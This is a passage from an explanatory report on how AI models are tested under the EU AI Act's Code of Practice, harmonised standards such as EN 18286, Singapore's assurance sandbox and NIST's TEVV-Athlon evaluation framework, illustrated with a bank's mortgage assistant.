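- **Outside evaluators.** The company must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable.

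The appendix is more specific about time than about prompts. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, and outside evaluators are also to get adequate time. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, well short of 20 business days. Companies also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

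This is far more demanding than the prompt-only testing that Part 8's proposers described. But under the code, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that says it followed Appendix 3 is mainly describing its procedure.

The two ISO/IEC documents could gain some legal use under this chapter, because companies "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover its provisions. Part 7's advice on red teaming might help companies test safeguards, but it probably wouldn't be enough alone. The chapter often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and a specification that takes years to write can't easily keep up with that.

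Companies don't have to sign the code. They can show compliance by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The underlying obligations are still binding. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

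### European harmonised standards

If a company conforms to a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act, which they do not do for a company that follows the code. This presumption begins only after the European Commission has checked the standard against the law and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

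In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Partly because of this delay, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and from August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

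Only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, was in place by late October 2026. It covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October when the Commission published the reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

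EN 18286 changes little for testing, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything". Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with how a company organises its work, and it mainly supports compliance with one article of the Act, Article 17. A company that conforms to it still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and robust.

Standards closer to testing are being drafted. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a CEN-CENELEC draft that would cover the step before testing, went to members for comment in May. By October, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Part 8 will not fill the gap automatically when it is published, because an ISO/IEC specification brings no presumption of conformity unless it becomes part of a European standard and the Commission publishes a reference to that standard.

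Europe's drafting process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters more for harmonised standards than it would for Part 8, because a company can use harmonised standards to show that it has obeyed the law.

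### Sandboxes and custom evaluations

Organisations can work on assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will behave as intended, without waiting for a certificate or a law. They can try out assurance methods in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the country's agencies count among the foundations of Part 8. Trials of this kind can show drafters whether a proposed requirement works on a real application before anyone has to meet it. The bank could take part to improve its tests, but this would not entitle it to claim that its assistant had passed anything.

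In the United States, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps organisations design their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the draft, numbered AI 200-2, on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. The framework has four stages, starts from the organisation's objectives and produces a "TEVV-Athlon", in which a system goes through a set of Events and Tools. These yield data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

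The bank might use its mortgage benchmark and a red-team exercise as Events, and correctness and confidentiality as the concepts behind its Blocks. It could add an Event that Part 8 may not cover, such as a trial testing whether customers choose worse mortgages after talking to the assistant. NIST wants the framework to assess real-world effects. The framework applies to chatbots, agents and systems that handle images.

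This flexibility has the same drawback as Part 8's lack of fixed numbers. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the approach with "one-size-fits-all tests", but a buyer comparing two assistants may want such a test. A buyer with enough influence could solve this by writing the Events, the scoring rules and the highest acceptable failure rates into the tender, and requiring every bidder to report against them.
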